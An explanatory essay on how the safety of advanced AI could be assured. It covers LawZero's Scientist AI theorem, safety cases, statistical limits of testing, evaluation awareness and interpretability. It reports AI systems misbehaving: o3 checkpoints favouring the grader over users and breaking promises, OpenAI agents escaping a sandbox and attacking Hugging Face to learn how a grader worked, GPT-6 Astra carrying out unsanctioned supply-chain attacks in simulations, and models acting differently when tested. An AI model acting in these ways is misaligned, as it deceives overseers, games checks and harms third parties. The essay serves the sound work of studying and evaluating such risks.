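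The predictor $Q$ then takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability, $Q(y \mid x)$. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. The builders start with a probability for every hypothesis about the world, the prior $P_0$, which favours short hypotheses. They then raise the probability of hypotheses that explain the dataset $D_n$ well and lower the rest:

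$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Once the builders have fixed the prior and the data, this number is fixed too, even if no computer could calculate it exactly. Training reduces a loss $J(Q)$, a measure of error that is zero only if $Q$ agrees with $P_n$ on every question. For harder questions, a trained helper called the Explainer proposes a set of intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. $Q$ gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several such sets. The posterior can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because it does not depend on what anyone will do with the answer.

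An honest predictor would also tell a poisoner whether a recipe works. So ordinary code around the predictor, the scaffold, asks two more questions before it releases anything: how probable is a harm $H$, which the designers have specified, if the answer goes out, and how probable is it if the system stays silent? The scaffold withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by at least a threshold $\alpha$:

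$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1% (an invented figure), releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

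This guardrail uses the same predictor that produces the answers, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm. The whole design therefore depends on what training produces.

### Training that ignores the effects of a prediction

LawZero gives the example of someone who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict the results. The player can reliably be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A system whose forecasts people act on can also make its forecasts come true, since a forecast of a bank run can start one.

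Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on a prediction's effects. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its developers may not reward it for answers that users liked, or choose between saved versions by how well each did after release. This excludes the reinforcement learning from human feedback that makes chatbots agreeable, and any other training that rewards future outcomes. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and training can penalise it for forecasting them wrongly but never for the consequences themselves.

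They also express this condition as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every probability in the prior. Applied to a predictor $Q$, it gives a twin, $\sigma Q$, that treats the swapped futures the other way round. Consequence-invariant training has to treat the twins alike:

$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

Here $Q \to Q'$ means that a training step turns the predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. A reward for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would break the symmetry, because the other twin would earn the reward after the swap.

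In the paper's toy example, a number $z$ goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance that it will go up, and any chance it announces between ¼ and ¾ becomes the true one. An exchange rate that follows a famous forecaster would behave a little like this. Every announcement in that range is perfectly accurate, so requiring only accuracy leaves the predictor free to steer $z$.

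Let $b(z)$ be the predictor's lean at position $z$, meaning its announced chance of a rise minus ½. The world of the example looks the same in a mirror that exchanges up with down and $z$ with $-z$. A predictor that respects the mirror must satisfy

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

A predictor that steers the number towards 10 from wherever it is must lean upwards at both 5 and −5. But the equation requires it to lean downwards at −5 exactly as strongly as it leans upwards at 5. So no predictor that satisfies the equation can steer to 10 from everywhere.

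But the equation does allow a predictor to steer the number towards 0, by pushing it down at 5 and up at −5, and Bengio and colleagues say that their condition gives no protection in this case. The equation also allows a predictor that pushes the number to 10 whenever it is above zero and to −10 whenever it is below, so that only the direction depends on chance. If $z$ is an exchange rate and a large move in either direction ruins people, this symmetry does not help them.

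The mirror image exists only because up and down are equally probable. In the real world, the condition protects against a harmful future only if that future has equally probable mirror images that a query can describe. An arbitrary collection of futures with the right total probability may well exist in theory, but that is not enough if no query can describe it. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. It is hard to say what the equally probable mirror image of an AI escaping human oversight would be.

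The example also assumes more symmetry than the design requires. Its finished predictor is mirror-symmetric, but only the training process has to be, because a half-trained predictor will make asymmetric errors anyway. Symmetrical training doesn't favor steering to 10 over steering to −10, but it could still produce either by accident. The safety theorem is an attempt to show that dangerous accidents are rare.

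### The safety theorem

A predictor counts as dangerous if, under the exact posterior $P_n$, releasing its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of the harm $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss groups together predictors that are about equally far from the posterior.

In each band, some fraction of randomly initialised predictors is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. Bengio and colleagues prove that at every step of training

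$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ at random initialisation, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so after training it is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either.

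Some invented numbers show how the bound behaves. Suppose that one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, so $R_{\text{shell}} = 10^{-9}$. If training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting one is at most

$$10^{3} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-6}$$

or one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a billion, the bound is 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the theorem then excludes nothing. Formally, the theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, and a billion is finite. All the reassurance comes from how small the two factors are.

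LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the aim as a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". The theorem supports a weaker claim, that training will probably not produce a predictor from the dangerous set. LawZero is more careful in its announcement of the result, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

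### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, which makes 10,000 wrong verdicts. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

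$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent. A network that misjudges one manipulative reply will often misjudge others like it, since the same weights handle them all. If a single flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the dangerous fraction could be close to one in a hundred.

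An appendix to the paper replaces independence with geometry. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ matter for the harm. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the harmful dimensions contain on average a share $m/d$ of its squared length. For any larger share $v$,

$$\Pr(\text{share} \ge v) \le \exp\!\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

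If $m$ = 10,000 and $d$ = 1 billion (again invented numbers), the average share is one part in 100,000, and the chance of at least ten times that share is below $10^{-30{,}000}$. High-dimensional geometry makes coordinated error extremely rare, provided that errors are equally likely in every direction. Bengio and colleagues accept that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes. This is a large exception, because safety engineers worry about exactly this kind of flaw, which barely affects the training loss but matters a great deal in use.

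$C_{\text{bad}}$ concerns only what training favours among predictors with the same loss. It can therefore be small even though training regularly finds extremely rare networks, such as those that can hold a conversation, because skill lowers the loss and so moves a predictor to a different band. Bengio and colleagues concede that training may favour some predictors within a band, but since no part of the training signal refers to the effects of an answer, a preference for the dangerous ones would have to be a coincidence.

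This argument is convincing for an elaborate plot aimed at one particular harm, but less so for a simple trait such as underrating every risk, which training could produce by chance. To counter this, the design requires a fixed minimum share of the training questions to concern harm, so that a predictor that underrates every risk has a higher loss.

Anyone who distrusts $C_{\text{bad}}$ can use a simpler result. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior's own guarded answers are safe, the predictor's are safe in the limit. But every real training run stops before that limit, and the main theorem is meant to cover the predictors that training produces before reaching it.

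### What someone would have to check

The premises differ greatly in how much support they have.

| Status | Premises and results |
|---|---|
| Proved | The exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The bound holds for any finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ that limits what training does. |
| Required of the builder | Every source goes in as a fact or as somebody's claim. Only the posterior has zero loss. No training signal depends on consequences. Enough training questions concern harm. The scaffold follows explicit rules that outsiders can audit. The posterior's own guarded answers are safe. |
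| Argued to be plausible | $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small. Real training gets close to the posterior. Sentences in ordinary language keep their intended meaning. |
| Measurable, at least in part | Whether a search finds dangerous predictors with similar losses. Whether features that training responds to, such as gradients, also predict danger. Whether the predictor distinguishes "X" from "A claimed X". |

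The builder's obligations are easier to check under this approach than when the guarantee is a rule hidden in the weights. Whether a training signal depends on consequences is determined by the training program, the data and the developer's habits. An auditor can read the program, and somebody could perhaps prove that it uses only the fixed dataset. The developer's habits are harder to audit. For example, a company that follows the ordinary commercial practice of keeping whichever version its customers liked best lets consequences shape the system again.

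The mathematical form of the condition is more troublesome. Bengio and colleagues write that invariance of the training process is hard to test or certify from a system's outward behaviour. They believe someone could design a loss that is invariant by definition, but they have not yet shown that their own suggested construction is. They also leave open exactly how invariance relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

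Contextualization so far exists only as a list of requirements, without an algorithm. Somebody, or more likely another AI, would have to sort an enormous amount of text, and a false claim labeled as fact would corrupt the training target. The target also depends on what the data reveal. If they do not reveal a hazard, the honest posterior misses it, and so does a perfect predictor. The theorem defines dangerous predictors in terms of the posterior, so it doesn't count this failure. For example, a new kind of fraud that the bank's records have never captured would pass the guardrail even if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

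The guardrail evaluates each answer separately, so it could accept a series of answers that together cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever deploys the system must check or assume that this does not happen. As with the earlier specifications, the designers also have to describe the harm correctly. The description can be less exact than a reward function would need to be, because training never pushes the predictor to find loopholes in it, although a person who wants the predictor's help may still look for them.

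Nobody can compute $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ directly. A team could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not establish it. Sampling networks at random is also impractical, because nearly all of them predict so badly that a researcher would almost never draw one in the low-loss bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at a given energy.

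A predictor might also contain information that it never puts into words. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because it has to state the intermediate claims behind an answer, and a rationale that does not support its conclusion raises the loss. But this covers only what the system can express in sentences. Bengio and colleagues admit that the weights could in principle contain an optimiser that gives coherent explanations and distorts only the verdicts about harm. The theorem still applies to such a predictor, because it counts as dangerous, but this only makes it part of the fraction $R_{\text{shell}}$, which nobody has measured.

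### Evidence that rewarding outcomes has side effects

The whole design responds to the diagnosis that rewarding outcomes in training gives a system goals its makers did not intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to do whatever it believes its grader (the process that scores its work) rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the models apart, the researchers had to separate what the grader rewards from what the developers intend.

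They worked with four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes would not do, since a capable model may recognise the test. They instead trained it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, until it had absorbed the belief. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain harmless coding style $f$ and that users prefer the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

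$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users dislike } f) - R(\text{grader dislikes } f,\ \text{users like } f)$$

A positive gap means that the model's behavior favors what the grader wants over what users want. Comparing two opposed beliefs matters because a model given information only about the grader might act as if users wanted the same thing.

The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader's opponent was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. It changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two parties. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

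The researchers then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The latest checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When those beliefs were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For the earliest checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

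More direct evidence about the cause comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards they could earn by tampering with the tests of their code. On one style of coding, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The main limits, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, are that the trend comes from a single training run, the tasks were short, and the extra training on invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs it targeted.

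An incident from the same summer shows the same tendency in agents that had not been given planted beliefs. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. They had already found a shortcut to the correct answers and attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that their answers would look legitimate. They were trying to evade a check that the grader did not perform, since it checked only whether the answers were correct.

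Some of those agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group, which a model that cares only about its own score would not do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, or more so, and carry different risks. So the evidence supports a general version of the diagnosis, that rewarding outcomes can make a model care about the reward process at the expense of what people asked for, but it is less clear which goals result.

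Højmark and colleagues did not test the proposed solution, because they had no model trained towards a Bayesian posterior to compare with o3. Such a predictor would also have something like a grader, the program that calculates its loss. It could learn to report whatever that program would mark as correct, which is the truth where the training data settle the question but might be something else where they don't. Forbidding rewards for effects on the world does not rule this out. The design depends on the loss agreeing with the posterior on every question, including questions about facts that nobody has observed.

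### What the guarantee covers

LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions. One inexpensive experiment would further train an existing language model on contextualized data with the new loss. Bengio and colleagues think this could show whether the method improves safety and reasoning, but that the real predictor should not start from such a model because it has already learned to imitate people.

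Starting from scratch is expensive, and outsiders have doubts about the cost. Dung and Mai, who wrote before the theorem appeared, treat Scientist AI as the most complete design of its kind, but say that only substantial empirical research can show whether it combines with how companies now train models. They add that even a mathematical guarantee of safety can fail if it defines safety too narrowly or if the safe system performs too poorly for anyone to use. Bengio and colleagues reply that sorting data into facts and claims removes no information, so their predictor could in principle match a language model. They also say that ordinary code can supply whatever agency a task requires.

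That reply is limited because the theorem covers only the predictor, and the bank's customer needs a system that pays bills. In this design the scaffold, perhaps with an untrusted AI agent inside it, would propose each payment, and the predictor would estimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor, interactions between several predictors, or deliberate misuse. An AGI that does most of the intellectual work people do would have to act at least some of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover those actions.

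So a builder who cites the theorem is offering a conditional guarantee. The theorem proves that the probability of danger is small if training meets certain premises, and no one has to examine the finished weights. Whether a particular training run meets those premises is a factual question, which the builder has to answer with audits of the training code, experiments and tests.

Bengio's more recent work combines the predictor with other checks. Lu and Bengio use the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new vulnerability. Conventional software controls and independent verifiers would also examine the proposal, and the system could refuse it, ask for a new plan or refer it to a person.

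## The view that testing and structured argument can justify trust

Most industries that make dangerous products rely on tests, audits and experience to decide whether a product is safe enough. Regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials, without a formal proof of what the drug does in the body. Aviation authorities certify aircraft in a similar way, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry has used structured safety arguments since 1965. Engineers in these fields use proof for some parts at most. People who would judge an AGI's built-in guarantee the same way want enough evidence, and a good enough argument connecting it to the guarantee, to make trust reasonable, without promising certainty.

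The Airbus A320, for example, made airliners depend on digital flight electronics. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified it even though the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. *Design for Validation* reports this and treats the certification as premature. Decades of flights have since provided evidence that the authority did not have at the time.

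The case for doing the same with AI is partly that proof is unavailable where people most want it. At a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, summarised in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), researchers agreed that testing provides no formal guarantee and that tests may not resemble real use. But they also found that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. And if Hatfield-Dodds is right that someone must still show that a proof's world model fits reality, that will take evidence and argument too. On this view, everybody ends up relying on arguments about evidence, so it makes sense to get good at making them.

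### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2025 that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth element, the scope within which the case holds.

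People most easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that an assistant makes an unwanted transfer less than once in 100,000 attempts, and the evidence is 300,000 tests without one. The claim follows only if the tests resemble real use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects what we know or assume to what we claim. Writing the rule down lets critics challenge it.

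In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. In Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety-critical systems, the people who write an assurance case must search for defeaters and either answer each one or record it as a residual doubt and assess the risk it leaves. They aim to leave no credible doubt that could overturn their confidence in the argument.

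AISI's *Safety Cases* lists several worked examples for AI, which differ mainly in their central claim. One is a template for arguing that a system lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. Another sketches a "control" argument that safeguards would contain a system even if it tried to cause harm. Others concern safeguards against misuse, and alignment through debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers.

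An assistant that pays bills can move money, so its developer can't use an inability argument, and a control argument suits it better. A short draft might claim that this version of the assistant will make fewer than one unwanted transfer in 100,000 over the next six months, for customers of one bank with a limit of £500 a day. A transfer is unwanted if the customer did not confirm it, or would not have confirmed it after reading it carefully. The second condition covers customers who tap "yes" from habit.

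| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money can leave only through the payment gate | Proof about the gate's code; audit of who holds the credentials | A shopping site has the customer's card on file | Remove saved cards; pay testers to look for other routes |
| The gate pays exactly what the customer confirmed | The same proof; tests of the phone app | A thief has the phone | The daily limit caps the loss; the bank accepts the rest |
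| Customers reject most unwanted payments | A trial that mixes wrong payments in with real ones | People stop reading; the assistant persuades them | Fewer prompts for routine bills, a day's delay for new payees; partly open |
| The assistant seldom proposes an unwanted payment | Thousands of simulated tasks | The assistant recognises the simulation | Compare with records of real use; examine the model's internals; open |
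| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | A frozen version; monitoring of incidents | Thieves invent a new trick | The case expires after six months, or at the first failure nobody can explain |

Formal proof supports the first two rows, so adopting this approach doesn't mean giving up proof. The last three rows depend on evidence about people and a trained model, and no proof about the gate can replace that evidence.

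Splitting up the claim also saves a great deal of testing. Checking it directly would take 300,000 clean transfers, with real customers looking at their phones. Suppose instead that the assistant proposes an unwanted payment in one task out of 1,000, and customers wrongly confirm one in 100 of these. The combined rate is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

and a few thousand trials are enough to estimate the two factors roughly. The multiplication, however, assumes that the customer is no worse at spotting the payments that fooled the assistant. An invoice forged well enough to fool one will often fool the other. If customers confirm one in five of those payments, the combined rate is one in 5,000, which is 20 times too high.

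Aerospace engineers met the same problem when they hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams each write a version. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently at the reliability levels that matter, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak. A developer who uses several imperfect safeguards around an AGI makes a similar assumption, usually without writing it down.

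The company that builds the bank assistant will also probably buy the underlying model from a laboratory. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robot maker in a similar position, which wanted to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one.

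### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. With $S$ for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and $A$ for basic awareness of its own situation, the argument has this form:

$$\text{severe harm} \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore no severe harm}$$

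The logic is valid, so the safety case depends on the two premises. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining them. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), praises the case for being unusually open about its structure and possible defeaters, but finds serious problems with both premises.

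The reviewers cite ordinary accidents against the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each case, someone with access to an important system made one bad change without any stealth, and the normal checks missed it. A defender of DeepMind could answer that these were mistakes, and that a model plotting harm would have to hide for longer. But the premise is that severe harm *requires* exceptional stealth, and the accidents make that hard to believe.

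The second premise relies on tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at stealth and situational awareness. To weigh this evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In symbols, for a claim $C$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\neg C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the evidence adds, and a ratio of 1 means it adds nothing. The reviewers thought exact figures would be too subjective, so they gave verdicts in words. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real deployment.

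A conclusion that a model cannot do something is easily overturned. AISI has shown that giving an agent more computing power during a test changes its measured ability, so a model may fail only because the testers stopped early. The reviewers also point out that DeepMind is working to improve many of the abilities that the safety case relies on the model lacking, because they make the product more useful.

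The review is limited too, because the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm, because the case didn't contain one. Still, the review supports AISI's 2024 argument that writing a case out in full lets people find exactly where they disagree, since the reviewers would have learned nothing about CrowdStrike from a table of test scores.

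### How much testing a very low failure rate requires

The rule that $n$ clean tests put the failure rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence, works for hours of operation too. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, and

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \text{ hours}}{8{,}766 \text{ hours per year}} \approx 340{,}000 \text{ years}$$

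*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a limit for civil airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The size of a fleet makes such a strict limit reasonable. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. AI products can have far more users than an airline. If 100 million people each made one transfer a day, the rate in the draft safety case would allow 1,000 unwanted transfers daily.

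Butler and Finelli used a requirement ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected time before a single failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years. They concluded that no statistical method could establish such reliability for this kind of software.

Their conclusion has an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly, and an AI assistant fits it rather well. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so a simulated flight is little faster than a real one. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. A bank assistant makes perhaps a few payments a day, and its developer can run many copies. With a million copies, three billion hours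 of testing takes 125 days. This would be expensive, but a large company could do it.

The harder problem is knowing how much evidence those hours provide. Butler and Finelli note that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. For three billion hours of work, the grader would have to be another AI, and its error rate would limit what the tests can show. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the grader misses one unwanted transfer in ten, and it is no evidence about a type of fraud that the grader always misses, however long the tests run.

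Unrealistic tests are another problem, because Littlewood and Strigini found no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. For example, testing a system with simulated customers who never forward strange emails gives no information about how it would behave with customers who do.

Finding and fixing failures also brings smaller and smaller gains. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and about 70 times after 130. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. This risk is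 greater for a trained model, because retraining it to remove one unwanted behaviour changes weights that affect everything else it does. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests should then start again from zero.

### What evidence about the design adds

Confidence in an aircraft rests on both its test hours and what engineers already know about how its designers worked, what materials they used and how similar aircraft have performed. Like this background knowledge, a design-level guarantee could give a reason for confidence in an AGI before testing begins.

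Suppose, for example, that after hearing the design argument we think there is a 10% chance that an assistant has a flaw that causes unwanted transfers. We then run 3,000 tests and see no failures. If the flaw would cause a failure in one test in 1,000 on average, the chance that it exists drops to about 0.5%. If it would cause a failure in one test in a million, the chance stays at almost exactly 10%. Passing the tests is strong evidence against common flaws, but our confidence that there are no rare ones still rests almost entirely on the design argument.

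For an AGI the rare flaws include the most dangerous ones, so the design argument matters most where tests can't check it. It would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a mistake, and that a system with such a mistake fails once in 1,000 hours. Then the chance of failure in any given hour is at least

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

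whatever the argument says about the case in which it is correct. To claim one in a billion, the developer would have to be about a thousand times surer of the argument, and few people are that sure of anything they haven't proved.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of software reliability that people can justify, but not far enough. They also explain why experience helps less in software than in mechanical engineering. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them. Software designers also often build radically new things, to which the record of older designs hardly applies. Both reasons apply to large neural networks that read text, where changing one word can change the action. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues likewise say that going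 from everyday reliability to that of aviation requires a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

Laboratories already use this kind of prior evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins its case about sabotage by AI models with a claim about what to expect before examining a model's behaviour. The claim is based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers find it to produce coherently misaligned models even on purpose. The theorem about Scientist AI could be used at the same point in a safety case. It is stated more carefully than most laboratories' reasons for confidence, though each of its two unmeasured factors would need a row in the table.

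### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Unlike a drug, which works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, a model might behave differently during a test if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to pick up signs of a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that this limits what can be concluded from behaviour alone.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's underlying disposition, which determines how it would act in every situation. The model chooses an action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, where $h$ is the interaction so far and $z$ is any clue about whether this is a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

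1. The testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible dispositions include some that let the model's behaviour depend on $z$.
3. Two different dispositions, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, lead to identical behaviour throughout the tests and to different behaviour somewhere else.

For every record $D$ that the tests could produce, it then follows that

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

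The proof multiplies the probabilities of each step in a conversation. The testers' steps have the same probabilities under both dispositions, and by the third assumption so do the model's, so the products are equal. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no method of scoring the tests can distinguish the two dispositions. For example, one assistant might always ask before paying, while another asks only when the payee looks like a test account. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

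The result depends mainly on the third assumption, that a perfect imitator is among the possibilities. The theorem does not establish whether training ever produces one. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit and does not call testing useless. A real model with a hidden disposition would have to read the clues correctly every time to avoid detection, and testers who vary their methods may catch its mistakes. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently when it saw explicit signs of evaluation, which shows that such conditional behaviour can arise.

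A second result is more useful to testers, because it limits how far behaviour can differ. Let $V$ be the largest possible difference, for any kind of action, between its probability in tests and its probability in use. Let $I(Z;R)$ measure how much the model's observations $Z$ reveal about which regime $R$ it is in. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If the clues reveal nothing, the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Suppose they let it guess correctly which one it is in 55% of the time. The clues then carry about 0.005 nats of information and the bound is 0.1, so an action that never happens in tests could still happen in up to a tenth of real cases. For a bound of one in a million, the model's best guess could be right no more than about 50.00005% of the time. Making tests more realistic therefore helps, but it can't by itself support the very low failure rates that a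 case for an AGI would need.

Realistic tests are also hard to build. In April 2026 AISI described testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The episode suggests that testers underestimate the clues they leave, but a single case can't establish how often frontier models recognise tests, which must depend a great deal on the test.

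However, models that could recognise a simulation still misbehave in simulations. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Tests therefore still catch dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, even though the theorem gives a reason to distrust a clean result.

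Anthropic answers the problem with a further claim about the model's abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and lists four general claims in it, including that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment like Anthropic's. If that is true, the imitator in the third assumption is not a realistic possibility. But this is another inability argument, and it will get weaker as models improve.

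### Looking inside the model

If two assistants behave differently in some situation, given the same inputs and surrounding code, they must have different weights or architectures. The information missing from behavioural tests is therefore inside the model, and someone who can read it could tell the honest assistant from the imitator. This is the best reply to the theorem, and Santos-Grueiro accepts it in principle, writing that verification would need evidence beyond inputs and outputs. It is still unclear whether a particular internal feature indicates robust good behaviour or only a habit that holds under test conditions.

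Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent and compute, already contributes to published safety cases. According to METR, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 using interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing, and found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals. This claim rests on all these sources together, without a separate assessment of the interpretability work.

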